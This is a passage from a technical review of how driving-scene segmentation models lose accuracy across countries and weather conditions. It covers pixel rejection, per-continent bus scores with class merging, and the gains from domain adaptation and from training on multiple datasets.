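### Rejecting doubtful pixels

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, asked how much of an image remains if a program throws away the doubtful pixels. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and recorded the 19 class probabilities that each gave to correctly labelled training pixels. For every class c, they calculated the mean μ_c of these lists of probabilities and their covariance S_c, which describes how the probabilities usually vary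 together. The doubtfulness of a new pixel with output o is its Mahalanobis distance from the class the network chose:

MD = √((o − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)ᵀ)

This is a distance measured in units of normal variation. If the probability of road averages 95% on real road pixels and typically varies by 2 points, a pixel at 89% is three units away (ignoring the other 18 probabilities). The program rejects pixels beyond some limit. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 100% minus the IoU of the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that remain. Their example safety requirement is at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage.

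The test images came from Cityscapes, BDD100K and two other German datasets, KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe and Audi's A2D2. Each cell gives the IoU before rejection and then the coverage at 15% risk, both in %:

| | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+ (MobileNet) | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5 / 99.2 | 80.1 / 98.2 | 81.0 / 98.7 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8 / 86.2 | 70.9 / 46.4 | 74.7 / 93.5 |
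| A2D2 | 59.4 / 0.3 | 52.8 / 0.0 | 68.8 / 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9 / 0.1 | 47.6 / 0.1 | 57.5 / 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 / 0.2 | 42.0 / 0.0 | 57.3 / 0.1 |

In Karlsruhe, two of the three networks met the requirement. On American and Israeli streets, none could get the risk down to 15% without rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. Even with the best network, keeping half the pixels would have meant a risk of 28.6%. For PSPNet, stricter limits sometimes raised the risk, because the program was rejecting correct pixels and keeping wrong ones. This can happen when a network is confidently wrong. If it gives a patch of dirt the same 19 probabilities as real road, the distance is small and the program keeps the patch.

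These are also best-case results, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the limit separately for each image, which a car can't do on the road. Rejecting a pixel doesn't remove the danger by itself. They point out that it is only a reason to drive more cautiously.

The A2D2 row suggests that foreign streets are not the main problem. Audi's images come from south-east Germany, yet the three networks lost 12 to 27 points of IoU on them, between half and five-sixths of what they lost in the United States. Henriksson and colleagues suspect that A2D2's finer class definitions caused the drop. The two BDD100K rows also suggest that location is not the main problem. The United States and Israel are very different places, but two of the networks' scores differed by no more than 2 points between them, and the third's by no more than 6. Like the similar scores in Rome and Tokyo, this hints at a common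 cause but doesn't prove one. Here the cause may be the labelling scheme or the resolution.

*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) reports more success at detecting mistakes. It tested Cityscapes-trained networks on Dark Zurich, a set of night images, and found that most mislabelled regions had high entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over many classes. This doesn't contradict the failure on American roads, because the test was at night in a Swiss city and a method can find most mistakes while also flagging many correct pixels.

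### Benchmarks that change several things at once

Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, argue that most tests between real datasets mix at least two kinds of change. Going from Cityscapes to ACDC, for example, changes the weather, location and camera together. They add that BDD100K and IDD lack the metadata needed to select images that differ in only one respect. Researchers still use Cityscapes to ACDC as a benchmark, and *ICM* (2026), for instance, treats it as a move from normal to adverse weather.

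Sakaridis and colleagues argue that recording in Switzerland removes location as a factor, because Cityscapes also comes from central Europe. They are probably close to right, since Cityscapes includes Zurich and the loss between similar cities seems to be a few points at most. But their argument doesn't account for any difference in cameras.

BDD100K's segmentation images come without locations, but Henriksson and colleagues found many of their identifiers in the dataset's object detection files, which include GPS coordinates. They used these to separate 3,281 American images from 362 Israeli ones. Knowing where an image comes from doesn't remove the differences between cameras, some of which did not point straight ahead.

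ACDC's paired images help separate the effect of weather from other causes of lost accuracy. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice, and a program aligned the two series of GPS readings to find each image's clear-weather counterpart. *BTSeg* (2023) calls the alignment approximate, and *WeatherProof* (2024) found the pairs too inconsistent for training methods that compare two images directly. The pairs are still close enough for measuring a loss of accuracy, because they show the same streets through the same camera.

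Schwonberg and colleagues trained on the clear images and tested on the bad-weather ones. Their DeepLabv2 results can be set beside those of Sakaridis and colleagues for the same type of network (mIoU in %):

| DeepLabv2 trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 33.5 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| ACDC, clear weather by day | 65.2 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| ACDC, the tested condition | 52.2 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 45.4 |

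When the streets and the camera are held constant, the score in fog nearly doubles, while the score at night hardly changes. Most of the drop that seemed to come from fog may therefore have had another cause, such as the GoPro. Night seems to lower the score whatever the camera.

The numbers aren't quite comparable, because the middle row comes from the validation images and the others from the test images, and the training recipes differ. The 65.2% in fog is higher than the ceiling below it, which shows that the middle row has some unfair advantage. Any clear-weather images of the test scenes in the training set would add to that advantage. But a general advantage should also have raised the night score, which stayed 13 points below its ceiling.

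If differences other than weather can cause so much of the accuracy loss on a weather benchmark, differences other than location could also cause much of the loss on location benchmarks. IDD has no equivalent of the middle row.

### An equivalent test for location

A location test can't copy ACDC's method, because a street in Hyderabad has no matching street in Hamburg. A team could instead build an intermediate dataset by taking the IDD camera to a few German cities, mounting it at the same height, filming at similar times of day and having the IDD annotators label the images. A Cityscapes-trained model would lose some accuracy on these images because of the camera and the labels, and any further loss on IDD would come mostly from differences between India and Germany. For example, if ResNet-50, which scores 76% on Cityscapes and 57% on IDD, scored a hypothetical 67% on the new German images,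 about half of the drop would be due to location. A few hundred labelled images might be enough for testing, and they would cost far less than a new training set.

Some of the data needed to compare the effects of a new country and bad weather already exists. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) proposes a single labelling policy for four driving datasets and supplies relabelling information for Cityscapes, IDD and Mapillary Vistas, which would reduce the differences in labels. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) includes images from different cameras and in different lighting, so that researchers can study how each affects the detection of unfamiliar objects. Its images come from India, and a set taken in Germany with the same cameras would allow a comparison between the two countries.

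Researchers should not match the images on traffic as well. Choosing only Indian images with as few motorcycles as a German street would remove part of what makes India a different place to drive, even though it would make the comparison neater. Reporting results for each class would show how much of the accuracy loss came from crowded traffic and how much from roads and buildings.

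## European models tested on six continents

Unlike IDD, Mapillary Vistas lets researchers compare a model's results in Europe with its results on five other continents, because one team labelled all the images under the same rules. Neuhold and colleagues suggested comparing regions this way in 2017, giving North America and Asia as examples. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison with models trained on Cityscapes. Buses scored far lower in Africa than in Europe. For the best-documented model, this was mainly because it outlined the buses but gave them the wrong class.

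Vistas doesn't include locations, so Nair and colleagues requested each image's coordinates from Mapillary's online service and sorted the images by continent. They left out the 5,000 test images, which have no location data, and used 10,547 of the remaining 20,000 in the final version of the study. They couldn't compare countries because some, such as Uganda and Mozambique, had only one image.

### Scoring each object separately

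The task was instance segmentation, in which a model outlines and classifies each object separately. Nair and colleagues tested several networks, including the widely used convolutional network Mask R-CNN and three versions of the newer OneFormer. The scores below are for OneFormer built on Swin-L, a large transformer, unless another network is named.

They preferred this task to semantic segmentation because an IoU calculated over pixels gives large objects most of the weight. Suppose a set of images contains one nearby bus of 100,000 pixels and ten distant ones of 1,000 pixels each. A model that labels the nearby bus perfectly and misses the rest has a bus IoU of 100,000 / 110,000, or 91%, although it found only one bus in eleven.

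Nair and colleagues therefore scored every object by itself. For each labelled object, their program takes the predicted outline of the same class that overlaps it most and calculates the IoU of the two. An object that the model missed gets 0. The score for a class on one continent is the average over the N objects of that class there:

score = (1 / N) · Σ IoU(true outline, best predicted outline)

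In the example with eleven buses, this score would be 1/11, or 0.09.

The usual measure for instance segmentation is average precision, which counts an outline as correct only if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, then repeats the test with stricter limits. Nair and colleagues objected that average precision can hide differences between continents. If a model's outlines of buses had an IoU below 0.2 in Africa and between 0.25 and 0.45 in Asia, average precision would be zero on both continents.

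This score is also unaffected by prior shift, because an average over real objects doesn't depend on how common the class is. But averaging over only real objects leaves out false detections, so a model could outline nonexistent buses on African streets without lowering its score.

The score also leaves out objects that cover less than 0.01% of the image, about 12 by 12 pixels at the size Nair and colleagues used. Such objects show almost no shape or texture. The results therefore apply only to objects that are reasonably close, though a driving system should also detect a distant motorcycle.

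### Which classes scored lower

| | Europe | Africa | North America | South America | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Scores for people and cars differed by at most 0.04 between any two continents. Bus scores fell from 0.43 in Europe to 0.17 in Africa, motorcycle scores from 0.46 to 0.24, and rider scores from 0.46 to 0.29. Cars and people are by far the most common of these objects in Cityscapes, so the models had many more examples of them, which may partly explain why their scores varied so little.

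The models scored higher on bicycles in Africa (0.51) than in Europe (0.46), so Africa wasn't the hardest continent for every class. Richer countries were affected too, since North America had the second-lowest bus score, well below South America and Asia. This fits the earlier transfers between Germany, India and the United States, where bus scores were low in every direction.

### Missed or misnamed

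Nair and colleagues found that in many of the mistakes in African and Asian images, the model outlined the vehicle correctly but gave it the wrong label. A bus labelled as a car can score zero, just as if the model had missed it. The model often labelled African buses and trucks as cars, and African and Asian motorcycles as bicycles. They suggest the cause is appearance, or design shift. Minibuses, a common form of public transport in Africa, look like large European cars or vans, and many of the motorcycles have thin wheels like a bicycle's.

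To measure how much of the loss came from wrong names, they scored the same predictions again after merging classes that the models tended to confuse. For buses, this works as follows:

1. The model's outlines stay exactly as they are.
2. The scoring program renames every car, bus and truck to one merged class, both in the human labels and in the predictions.
3. For each real bus, it finds the outline of the merged class that overlaps it most. If the model had outlined a bus with an IoU of 0.6 and called it a car, the bus scored 0 before and now scores 0.6.
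4. The program averages these values over the real buses only, so the result is still a score for buses.

They treated motorcycles and bicycles as a second merged class, and people and riders as a third. After merging, the scores for buses and trucks were:

| | Europe | Africa | North America | South America | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
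| Bus | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The difference in score between European and African buses shrank from 0.26 to 0.02. The model outlined African buses about as well as European ones but misclassified them much more often.

If the IoU was 0.8 whenever the model outlined a bus, it would have outlined and correctly named roughly 54% of buses in Europe and outlined but misnamed another 14%. In Africa, it would have correctly named only 21% and misnamed 44%. It would have missed about a third of buses completely on both continents. Other plausible IoU values would give a similar contrast.

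Europe's bus score also rose, from 0.43 to 0.54, so the model mislabels buses in Europe too. Nair and colleagues attribute this largely to partly hidden buses, where too little of the bus is visible for the model to distinguish it from a car.

Nair and colleagues measured the spread between continents with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the six scores divided by their mean. For buses, merging raised the mean from 0.34 to 0.55 and lowered the standard deviation from about 0.09 to 0.016, so the coefficient fell from 0.26 to 0.03. That is a reduction of 89%, which probably differs from the 90% they report because of rounding. The remaining spread is close to the 0.02 for people and for cars before any merging.

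The first version of the paper used the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, instead of the coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation is the better choice here because, with six continents, the interquartile range doesn't depend on the lowest score. Africa's bus score could have dropped from 0.17 to zero without changing the interquartile range.

### What counts as a bus

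The labelling rules make this kind of mistake more likely. According to Cordts and colleagues, a bus in Cityscapes is a vehicle for nine or more people in public or long-distance transport, while a van whose cabin and cargo space form one body is a car. Two vans of the same shape can therefore belong to different classes depending on whether they carry paying passengers or parcels. A van-shaped vehicle in Germany is usually a car by this rule, so "car" is a good guess there, but it is often wrong in a city where minibuses provide much of the public transport. Some of the misnaming therefore comes from prior shift as well as design shift.

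Vistas may define its vehicle classes slightly differently from Cityscapes. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* notes that the Vistas car class includes vans and pickup trucks, whereas Cityscapes counts pickups as trucks. A model that follows the Cityscapes rule will label pickups as trucks and lose points on cars in Vistas. The effect seems small, because merging raised the car score by no more than 0.01 on any continent. The boundary between vans and minibuses could matter more. If the Vistas annotators labeled a vehicle as a bus where the Cityscapes annotators would have labeled it as a car, the model would lose points for applying the rule it was trained on, especially where such vehicles are common.

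### Losses that merging doesn't explain

Merging removed much less of the loss for trucks. The difference between Europe and Africa was 0.14 before merging and 0.10 after, so most of the loss in Africa comes from trucks that the model missed or outlined badly. The coefficient of variation for trucks fell from about 0.11 to 0.07.

Merging barely changed the score for bicycles, which rose from 0.46 to 0.47 in Europe and stayed at 0.51 in Africa. The models therefore seem to mislabel motorcycles as bicycles much more often than the reverse. Even for motorcycles, merging explained only part of the difference between Europe and Africa.

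For the classes with large differences, Nair and colleagues attributed 10% to 90% of the variation in outlines to wrong names, depending on the class and model. The title of their paper fits buses much better than bicycles or trucks. In the first version, they also called localization (finding and outlining objects) "geographically robust", which is hard to reconcile with the African truck score. They softened this claim in the later version.

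Merging may also slightly exaggerate the role of naming. It lets the program pick the best overlap from a larger set of outlines, so a score can rise but never fall. If the model misses a bus but its outline of a car parked in front spills over onto the bus, the bus gets some credit after merging. This risk is greater for the bounding boxes that Nair and colleagues also scored, because boxes around neighbouring vehicles often overlap.

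### How close this comes to a test of location

The Cityscapes models were tested on images from new cameras, labeled by new annotators, on every continent, including Europe. Comparing their accuracy in Africa and Europe therefore removes much of the effect of those changes, which a comparison between Cityscapes and IDD can't do. Neuhold and colleagues had 69 professional annotators follow one protocol, and a different person checked each image. They also applied the same selection rules everywhere, requiring images of at least 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and rejecting those with strong motion blur, very wide angles, major windshield reflections or a large part of the car's own hood.

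However, the European images come from across the continent, not just from Germany and its neighbours, so the comparison doesn't include any accuracy the models lose within Europe, for example between Stuttgart and Lisbon.

The mix of cameras, weather, seasons and times of day may also vary by continent. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated street images that draws on Mapillary photographs from 23 countries, describes pictures taken from dashboards, bicycles and on foot. Objects such as buses look different from a sidewalk than from a traffic lane.

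The scores for people and cars help rule out some of these explanations. If African images were blurrier, darker or taken from odd angles, people and cars should have scored much lower too, but they lost only 0.04 each, while buses lost 0.26. After merging, buses lost only 0.02. For poor image quality to explain this, it would have to impair the model's ability to name a bus but not its ability to outline one. That is possible, but it is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

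The way Neuhold and colleagues chose the images may also have skewed the scores. They favoured scenes with many objects or rare classes, and they sometimes ran a model trained on the images they had already labelled and picked new images on which it did worst. If that model was weakest in places it had rarely seen, this method would have selected unusually hard images there. A Cityscapes model would probably struggle with those images too, so its scores would overstate the loss on an ordinary African street.

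All the models were trained on Cityscapes, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate a model could be if it were trained on images from the places tested. A model trained on African images would presumably identify minibuses better, but some minibuses may look so much like private vans that no model could reliably tell them apart.

### 154 images of Africa

Nair and colleagues report that the African scores come from only 154 images with 80 buses. Chance is unlikely to explain the low bus score. If each bus scored either 0 or 0.8, as in the rough calculation above, the margin of error for 80 buses would be about ±0.07, so the true score would lie between 0.10 and 0.24, still far below Europe's 0.43. The merged score of 0.52 has a margin of about ±0.08, so African buses could be noticeably harder to outline than European ones, or slightly easier.

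These margins assume that the buses are independent of one another. They would be wider if many of the 80 stood in the same few bus stations. 154 images also can't represent a continent, however many buses they contain. Mapillary's coverage is uneven within cities too. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) measured how far the distribution of images departs from even coverage of the roads, and Dakar's Mapillary images departed the most among ten listed cities. *GeoFidelity-Bench* adds that informal settlements and the outskirts of cities are under-represented.

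The coefficient of variation gives Africa's 80 buses as much weight as all the buses in Europe. Without Africa, merging reduces the coefficient for buses by about 85%, from 0.14 to 0.02. Excluding Africa makes the differences between continents about half as large, but wrong names still explain most of them.

Nair and colleagues excluded almost half of the 20,000 images, mostly because they could not find the images' coordinates. If the excluded images came disproportionately from certain contributors or countries, the remaining ones would not represent each continent accurately. Averages over whole continents also hide differences between countries. Asia's bus score of 0.36 could combine a high score in Japan with a very low one in India, or the reverse.

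The bus result also depends on the network. Nair and colleagues report in an appendix that the object detector Faster R-CNN scored 0.36 on African buses and 0.30 on European ones before any merging. One possible reason is that such detectors often put several boxes with different labels on the same object. If a minibus gets one box labelled "car" and another labelled "bus", the bus score uses the better match and ignores the other box. A model that gives each object only one label misses the match if that label is "car". The African bus score would then depend partly on how a network labels uncertain objects and partly on how well it recognises minibuses.

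### Would coarser classes help?

Nair and colleagues advised anyone who uses a European model worldwide to prefer broad classes, such as "four-wheeled vehicle", over "car", "bus" and "truck". In the later version of the paper, they are more cautious about how much this helps. Merging classes changes only how a program scores the output, so the outlines stay the same and the car gets no new information about the street.

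The broad class is often enough to avoid a collision, because braking in time for a minibus depends on its position and speed, whatever it is called. Predicting what a vehicle will do next is harder without the specific class. A bus stops often and lets out passengers, who may walk into the road, and a motorcycle can pull away from a junction much faster than a bicycle. Merging pedestrians with riders would lose the most useful information, because riders move with the traffic and pedestrians usually cross it.

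Still, a correct broad class may be safer than a wrong narrow one. Software that labels a minibus only as a four-wheeled vehicle can allow for passengers getting out, which it may not do if it labels the minibus a private car. But a car that relies on the broad class will drive too cautiously around ordinary traffic.

A driving system can choose how specific to be for each object. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* trains a model on narrow classes that don't overlap and adds up their probabilities to get the probability of a broader class. An object rated 45% car, 35% bus and 15% truck is then a four-wheeled vehicle with 95% probability, and the software can use a narrow class only when one clearly leads. This helps when the model splits a minibus's probability among several vehicle classes, but not when it labels the minibus a car with 95% confidence. De Jorge and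 colleagues found that confidence is less reliable on foreign streets.

The opposite approach is to add classes that fit local traffic. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers Indian traffic, has separate classes for vans, minibuses and Tempo Travellers, and defines them by visible features. A Tempo Traveller is larger than a van and has a tall roof and a protruding front, while a minibus is larger still and often has a flat front. A model can learn these differences from images, whereas the Cityscapes rule about public transport does not always match something visible. Adding such classes also requires local labels.

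*BMD-45* (2026) suggests that local labels can make a large difference. It tested vehicle detectors on images from fixed traffic cameras in India. Detectors trained on UA-DETRAC, an older traffic-camera dataset, had an average precision of 33.6%, against 83.8% for detectors trained on the Indian images. Vehicle classes missing from UA-DETRAC don't explain the whole gap. The comparison doesn't separate the remaining misclassification from poor localization, and the two datasets differ in camera position as well as country.

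### Comparing countries and traffic signs

Newer datasets could support tests by city or by country, but none of those described here repeats the six-continent comparison with hand-drawn outlines. *DRAFE* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which detectors trained in one set of cities are tested on hidden images, some of them from new cities. The competition keeps ten detailed classes, including van, pickup truck and three kinds of larger truck, so it would penalise the confusions that merging classes removes. *DRAFE* also notes that naming and localisation errors differ between detectors, which is another reason not to generalise from Swin-L alone.

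*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) contains over 36,000 hours of dashcam video from 238 countries and territories. That is easily enough to compare countries, and people labelled each segment as day or night, so a researcher could hold the lighting roughly constant. But a detection model produced the labels for vehicles and people, so testing a European model against them would measure how often the two models agree. If both called African minibuses cars, the European model would appear to make no mistake. Researchers would first need people to label a sample from each country.

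Traffic signs were among the classes that lost the most accuracy in Rome, Taipei and India, but they need a separate test. Nair and colleagues could not include them because Cityscapes outlines individual objects only for people and vehicles. Mapillary's *Train recognition models for street scenes* lists a dataset that could be used instead, with 100,000 images from around the world and boxes around signs of more than 300 types. Merging all the sign types into one class would show whether a European detector misses foreign signs or only misreads their type. If it finds most of them but misreads their type, local examples of each sign could fix much of the problem. A detector that misses the signs would also need to learn what signs look like in that country and where to expect them.

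## Adding unlabelled images or training data from more places

A model may lose accuracy abroad because its training images show too few kinds of street. If so, adding images from more places should recover most of the loss, with no change to the network and no labels from the new city. In experiments, training on labelled images from around the world closed most or all of the accuracy gap to a locally trained model in the United States, but only about half of it in India.

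### Adaptation and generalization on one network

Two kinds of method are meant to improve accuracy in a new place without new labels. Domain adaptation, like Chen and colleagues' 2017 method, uses unlabelled images from the new place. Domain generalization uses no images from there and is meant to make the model less dependent on the look of its training images. Researchers had usually tested the two with different networks and datasets, so their results weren't comparable. In *Empirical Generalization Study* (2023), Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman tested two methods of each kind with the same network, a DeepLabv2 built on ResNet-101, and scored them on the 19 Cityscapes classes.

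All four methods trained on the 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images. The adaptation methods, ProDA and SAC, also used 25,000 unlabelled images, 7,000 from BDD100K and 18,000 from Mapillary Vistas. Both train on the network's own predictions as pseudo-labels, and ProDA gives a prediction less weight if the pixel's features are far from the average for the predicted class. The generalization methods, RobustNet and WildNet, used no extra street images. RobustNet suppresses features that change with an image's style, such as its colours and contrast, while WildNet varies the style during training.

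The test images came from three datasets that none of the methods had used: IDD, KITTI (from Karlsruhe) and WildDash, a worldwide collection with many hazardous scenes.

| mIoU (%) | WildDash | IDD | KITTI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes labels only | 32.9 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| RobustNet (generalization) | 38.1 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| WildNet (generalization) | 42.3 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
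| SAC (adaptation) | 44.2 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 49.4 |
| ProDA (adaptation) | 50.9 | 55.7 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Labels for Cityscapes, BDD100K and Vistas | 53.2 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Labels for all six datasets | 59.1 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 63.0 |

Both adaptation methods beat both generalization methods on average, although SAC's lead was small. The shared network put the generalization methods at a disadvantage because their inventors had used a stronger decoder, the part that turns features into a map of classes. The *Supplementary Material* by Piva and colleagues reports averages of 50.8% for RobustNet and 52.1% for WildNet with that decoder. That cuts ProDA's lead over WildNet from 8.5 points to 4.

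Piva and colleagues report in their abstract an increase of up to 30% on unknown data without extra labels, but that figure is not in any of their tables. The nearest match is ProDA's gain over the network trained only on Cityscapes, from 42.0% to 56.1% mIoU, which is 14.1 points or a relative increase of 34%. On IDD alone, the relative increase is 28%.

Generalization methods lowered accuracy when the labelled images were already varied. In a second experiment, Piva and colleagues used Vistas as the labelled dataset, and the network averaged 52.0% without any special method. RobustNet and WildNet lowered this by 3.5 to 6.4 points, probably, they suggest, because Vistas has no dominant style for such methods to estimate and remove. ProDA, with Cityscapes and BDD100K as its unlabelled images, reached 56.8%, almost the same as the 56.1% it reached with Cityscapes as the labelled dataset, even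 though Vistas has six times as many labelled images.

### A similar gain in Karlsruhe and in India

Not all of ProDA's gain comes from covering more places. It raised the score by 12.2 points in India and by 12.0 points in Karlsruhe, a German city that should look familiar to a network trained on Cityscapes. The Karlsruhe figure is rough because it comes from only 40 images, but ProDA also gained 4.6 points on Cityscapes itself, much as Hoffman and colleagues' method had. Much of the improvement in India may therefore come from more varied cameras and lighting, or from the extra training, rather than more varied streets.

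Piva and colleagues also test on unseen datasets, which do not necessarily show unseen places. Vistas covers Asia, so the unlabelled images may include some Indian streets.

Training on a quarter of the unlabelled images, about 6,250, produced 11.4 of the 14.1 points. Labelling the images would have added little on the unseen datasets, where the network trained on labels for all three datasets averaged slightly less than ProDA. But on BDD100K and Vistas, that network scored about 6 points more. Labels seem to help most on the dataset they come from, perhaps because the network learns that dataset's labelling rules as well as what its streets look like.

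The class scores fit this explanation. ProDA raised the average score on the three unseen datasets from 35.2% to 63.2% for person, from 20.5% to 55.9% for motorcycle and from 34.5% to 58.7% for traffic sign. All three are within 3 points of the scores of the network trained on labels for all six datasets, or above them. Bus rose to 56.5% and sidewalk to 43.0%, but the network trained on all six reached 77.4% and 58.4%. The appearance or definition of buses and sidewalks changes from one dataset to another. If a network labels minibuses as cars, training on its own predictions will tend to reinforce the mistake.

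### Merging seven labelled datasets

Labelled datasets are harder to combine than unlabelled images because each has its own class list. *MSeg* (2020) combined Cityscapes, BDD100K, IDD, Vistas and three datasets of indoor or everyday scenes, and manually reduced their 316 classes to 194.

A program can merge classes, for example by renaming the crosswalks, bike lanes and potholes in Vistas to "road", but splitting a class takes manual work. Two of the everyday datasets label everyone as "person", while Vistas separates pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists, so paid online workers had to look at each outlined person and choose a class. They reclassified 221,323 outlined objects in more than 80,000 images. Five workers judged each batch, and at least a tenth of the tasks had known answers, to catch careless work.

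The team then tested the combined training set on three driving datasets that it didn't include. They used HRNet-W48, a convolutional network that keeps a high-resolution version of the image throughout:

| mIoU (%) | WildDash | CamVid | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistas, the best single dataset | 55.2 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
| Seven datasets, classes matched by name only | 59.7 | 56.2 | 62.6 |
| Seven datasets, one class list | 64.5 | 83.5 | 62.6 |
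| Seven datasets, one class list and relabelled objects | 63.1 | 83.1 | 63.7 |

The full combination scored 8 points higher than Vistas alone on WildDash, about the same in Cambridge (CamVid) and 5 points lower in Karlsruhe. The WildDash result is the most relevant to unfamiliar places, but it is based on only 70 images. The 28% improvement that the team reports uses COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, as its baseline instead of Vistas. It also averages six test sets, half of which show indoor or everyday scenes.

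For driving, the improvement came from the shared class list. Relabelling objects changed the scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Part of the gain on CamVid probably comes from the scoring, because when the team matched classes by name only, a correct prediction under a slightly different name counted as a mistake.

### Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth

In *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to combine datasets with conflicting labels without relabelling them. In their example, Cityscapes labels a motorcyclist "rider", while Vistas has a "motorcyclist" class and no "rider" class.

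Ordinary training adjusts the score of each class in proportion to P − Y, where P is the predicted probability and Y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Suppose the network gives a motorcyclist a 50% probability of being a rider. Cityscapes labels the motorcyclist as a rider, so the adjustment is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Vistas uses a different label, so the adjustment is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. The two adjustments cancel out, and the network learns nothing about riders from the pair.

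Kim and colleagues' method, UniSeg, gives each class its own yes-or-no probability and skips any class that the image's dataset doesn't label. A program then finds related classes by comparing the network's responses to them, so that a motorcyclist also counts as a rider. The program also wrongly counts a ground animal as a person.

They tested this by leaving out one of four datasets at a time and training HRNet-W48 on the other three. The last column gives the score of an ordinary network trained on all four, which serves as a rough ceiling (mIoU in %):

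| Left out and tested | Ordinary training | UniSeg | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62.1 | 65.8 | 80.4 |
| BDD100K | 56.8 | 57.9 | 67.1 |
| IDD | 49.2 | 52.9 | 70.4 |
| Vistas | 51.8 | 53.4 | Not comparable |

(Vistas has no usable ceiling because the network trained on it has to distinguish many more classes. The IDD ceiling is also approximate, since it includes classes such as auto-rickshaw that the other three datasets lack.)

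With ordinary training, the gap is 10 points on BDD100K, 18 on Cityscapes and 21 on IDD. UniSeg narrows it by 1 to 4 points. The gap on Cityscapes, which shows German streets, is surprising because Vistas includes European images. In the *MSeg* experiments, the same type of network scored 69.7% on Cityscapes after training on Vistas alone, almost 8 points more than Kim and colleagues' ordinary network reached with Vistas, BDD100K and IDD together. The training details differ, but conflicting labels may have lowered accuracy more than images from two additional countries raised it. The gaps in the table are therefore probably larger than the effect of location alone.

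Training on images from more places usually improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' other tests, but not always. Ordinary training on all four datasets gave an average of 63.7% across KITTI, WildDash and CamVid, compared with 56.8% when they picked the best single dataset for each test. With UniSeg, however, leaving out the Indian images raised the average from 67.4% to 68.0%. Including them raised accuracy by 0.6 points on WildDash but lowered it by 2.8 points on KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe.

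### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what a team has to collect in the new place. Piva and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison on one network, with BDD100K and IDD as the new places (mIoU in %):

| Remedy | Needed from the new place | BDD100K | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cityscapes labels only) | Nothing | 43.2 | 43.5 |
| Generalization method | Nothing | 44 to 48 | 49 to 51 |
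| Labels from around the world (Vistas) | Nothing | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Cityscapes labels and ProDA | Unlabelled images for BDD100K, nothing for IDD | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Vistas labels and ProDA | Unlabelled images for BDD100K, nothing for IDD | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Labels from the new place | Images and labels | 54.4 | 68.9 |

A network trained on Vistas did as well on American streets as one trained on BDD100K's own labels, but on Indian streets it closed only 45% of the gap between training on Cityscapes and training on local images. The *MSeg* experiments used a stronger network and got similar results, with training on Vistas closing 84% of the gap on BDD100K and 50% on IDD.

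Vistas has more than twice as many training images as either BDD100K or IDD, which accounts for some of these gains. Even so, a 14-point gap remains in India, and more images of the same kind would probably not close it. The gap could come from traffic that Vistas rarely shows, or from IDD's camera and labelling rules.

Piva and colleagues' network trained on BDD100K scored 51.8% on IDD, 8 points more than their network trained on Cityscapes. In Varma and colleagues' earlier experiment, the American-trained model came out behind because of its five scores of zero. Piva and colleagues' result makes it more likely that those zeros were an error.

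### Unlabelled local images on top of varied training data

It is less clear how much unlabelled local images improve a model already trained on worldwide data. In Piva and colleagues' experiment with labelled Vistas images, ProDA's score on Cityscapes rose from 60.1% to 67.7% with unlabelled images from Cityscapes and BDD100K.

In *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing*, Fan, Shu and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain in a similar test. Their method combines several trained models and adapts them to unlabelled local images without the original training data, which a company may not be allowed to share. On 16 Cityscapes classes, a network trained on Vistas scored 65.0% and one trained on BDD100K scored 58.4%. Combining and adapting the two gave 65.5%. ProDA may have gained more partly because it kept its labelled images during adaptation.

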